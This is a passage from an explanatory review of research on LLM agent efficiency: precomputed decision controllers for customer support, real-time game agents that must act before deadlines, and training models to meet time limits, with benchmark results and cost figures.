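First place doesn't prove that the code decides better than a model would. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the gains and costs would take controlled comparisons. Revisions didn't always help, as the program's rating in the negotiation game fell from 2,923 to 1,844 before recovering to 2,762.

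### Solving a recurring decision once

Rules that a language model writes still depend on its judgment of the best move. *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) instead calculates the best move from logged runs. It describes the task as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states, the moves available in each, the cost of each move, and the probabilities of what happens next. A standard algorithm then finds the moves with the lowest expected total cost.

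The main test is telephone support, with language models playing the customers. The state records what kind of problem the customer has, whether it is fixed, whether anything blocks a repair, and which check comes next. Simple rules extract these facts from each message. In 1,721 training conversations, the agents wrote over 18,000 different messages, but only 69 different states occurred.

In past picture-messaging cases, airplane mode was on 49% of the time and the SIM card was at fault 50% of the time. Checking airplane mode took the customer 1.09 turns on average, and checking the SIM card took 2.86. The airplane mode check comes first because its probability of finding a fault is 0.45 per turn, compared with 0.18 for the SIM card check.

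During a conversation, a controller looks up the move and sends a prepared message or account command in about 66 microseconds. If it can't interpret the customer's message, or if the state is new, it passes that turn to the language model. Unlike routing, which selects the model to call, this controller decides whether to call one at all.

The table shows the results for the last version of the controller on 114 tasks:

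| Agent | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 33 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with the controller | 109 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 110 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the controller | 112 | 0.25 |

With Opus, the cost per conversation fell from 49 cents to 1.2 cents, so a controller that costs $1,000 to build pays for itself after about 2,100 conversations. In two earlier tests, the customer's total waiting time fell from about 80 seconds to about 3.

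The calculated order of the checks helped little. In an earlier test, Qwen solved 102 of 114 tasks with that order and 97 with a random one. The controller helped more by making every relevant check, while Qwen alone often transferred the customer to a human too soon. Putting the procedure and the prepared messages into Qwen's prompt worked almost as well, with 99 tasks solved, but it saved nothing because Qwen still made 19.4 calls per conversation.

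The method works best when most of the task consists of choosing among known moves. In a stock-ordering test, the solution made no model calls and scored 0.625, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. When the agent had to repair software, the state determined only 15% to 22% of its turns, because most of the work was writing new code. The best version succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts and the agent alone in 14, a difference that could be due to chance. Vatsa and Eiers also found no gain on two retail benchmarks, where the agent already solved most tasks.

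### Games that don't wait

Some decisions vary too much to solve in advance but still have deadlines. Most tests of agents avoid this problem by pausing the environment while the model reasons. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes the pause in three games: crossing a road, steering a growing snake, and cooking with a partner. The game advances each time the model has generated a fixed number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the game applies a default move, such as continuing straight ahead. Counting tokens instead of seconds makes the results independent of the hardware.

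An agent that used DeepSeek-R1 to plan several moves ahead scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game allowed enough time to generate 32,000 tokens per move. When there was time for only 4,000, it scored 0.05 because the game had changed by the time its plan was ready. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, responded in time at every game speed, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones.

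Wen and colleagues then ran both models in parallel. R1 keeps planning, while V3 reads the unfinished plan and chooses a move before each deadline. The combined agent scored 0.90 with 32,000 tokens per move and 0.58 with 4,000. They also had R1 write a program to play the games, much as GPT-5.5 did for GLEE. The program helped in the road-crossing game, where a simple algorithm works, but in the other two games it did worse than choosing moves directly.

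Even the fastest of these games was slow by everyday standards. At 100 tokens per second, 4,000 tokens take 40 seconds.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, used much shorter intervals, from 400 tokens per move down to 50, or half a second at the same speed. They trained Qwen3-4B on the games Frogger and Snake. If the games paused during training, the model lost at least 97% of its reward at the highest speed. Three changes to the training, added one after another, greatly improved its rewards in Snake:

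| Training | 200 tokens per move | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game pauses while the model reasons | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| The model also sees new positions as it reasons | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| The game also speeds up gradually during training | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The last change helped less on a version of Snake that the model hadn't practised, raising the reward from 0.57 to 0.60 at 50 tokens per move. Some reasoning was still useful at high speed. At every speed tested, the fully trained model matched or beat a version that output only moves.

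### Models with a clock

A model doesn't know how much time has passed unless something tells it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, gave a model a time limit in seconds and a tool that reports the time used so far. They first trained Qwen3-8B on examples of solutions that met their limits, then applied reinforcement learning with this reward:

- **Late answer:** 0
- **Wrong answer on time:** f
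- **Correct answer on time:** f + r + λ × sin(πt / 2T)

Here f is a fixed reward for finishing on time in the right format, r is the reward for a correct answer, t is the time used, T is the limit, and λ is a weight. The last term does the opposite of a length penalty by rewarding a correct answer slightly more when the model uses more of the available time.

Ma and colleagues then cut the time limit to 75% of what each model normally needed. The trained model finished 53% of AIME problems on time, up from 30% for the original, and accuracy rose from 27% to 33%. Most of the improvement came from the examples, which alone raised the on-time share to 47%.

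The best model size also depended on how fast the tools were. Suppose an agent has 120 seconds, and a small model takes 2 seconds per turn and a large one 6. With instant tools, the small model gets 60 turns and the large one 20. If each tool call takes 50 seconds, both get only two turns, so the quality of each turn matters more than the model's speed. In the tests on text adventure games, a model with 8 billion weights beat those with 14 and 32 billion in one of the four games when the tools had no delay and the limit was 50 to 120 seconds. With a delay of about 50 seconds, the largest model did best in all four. Models with 4 billion weights or fewer did worse than larger ones at every tool speed, even though they could take more turns.
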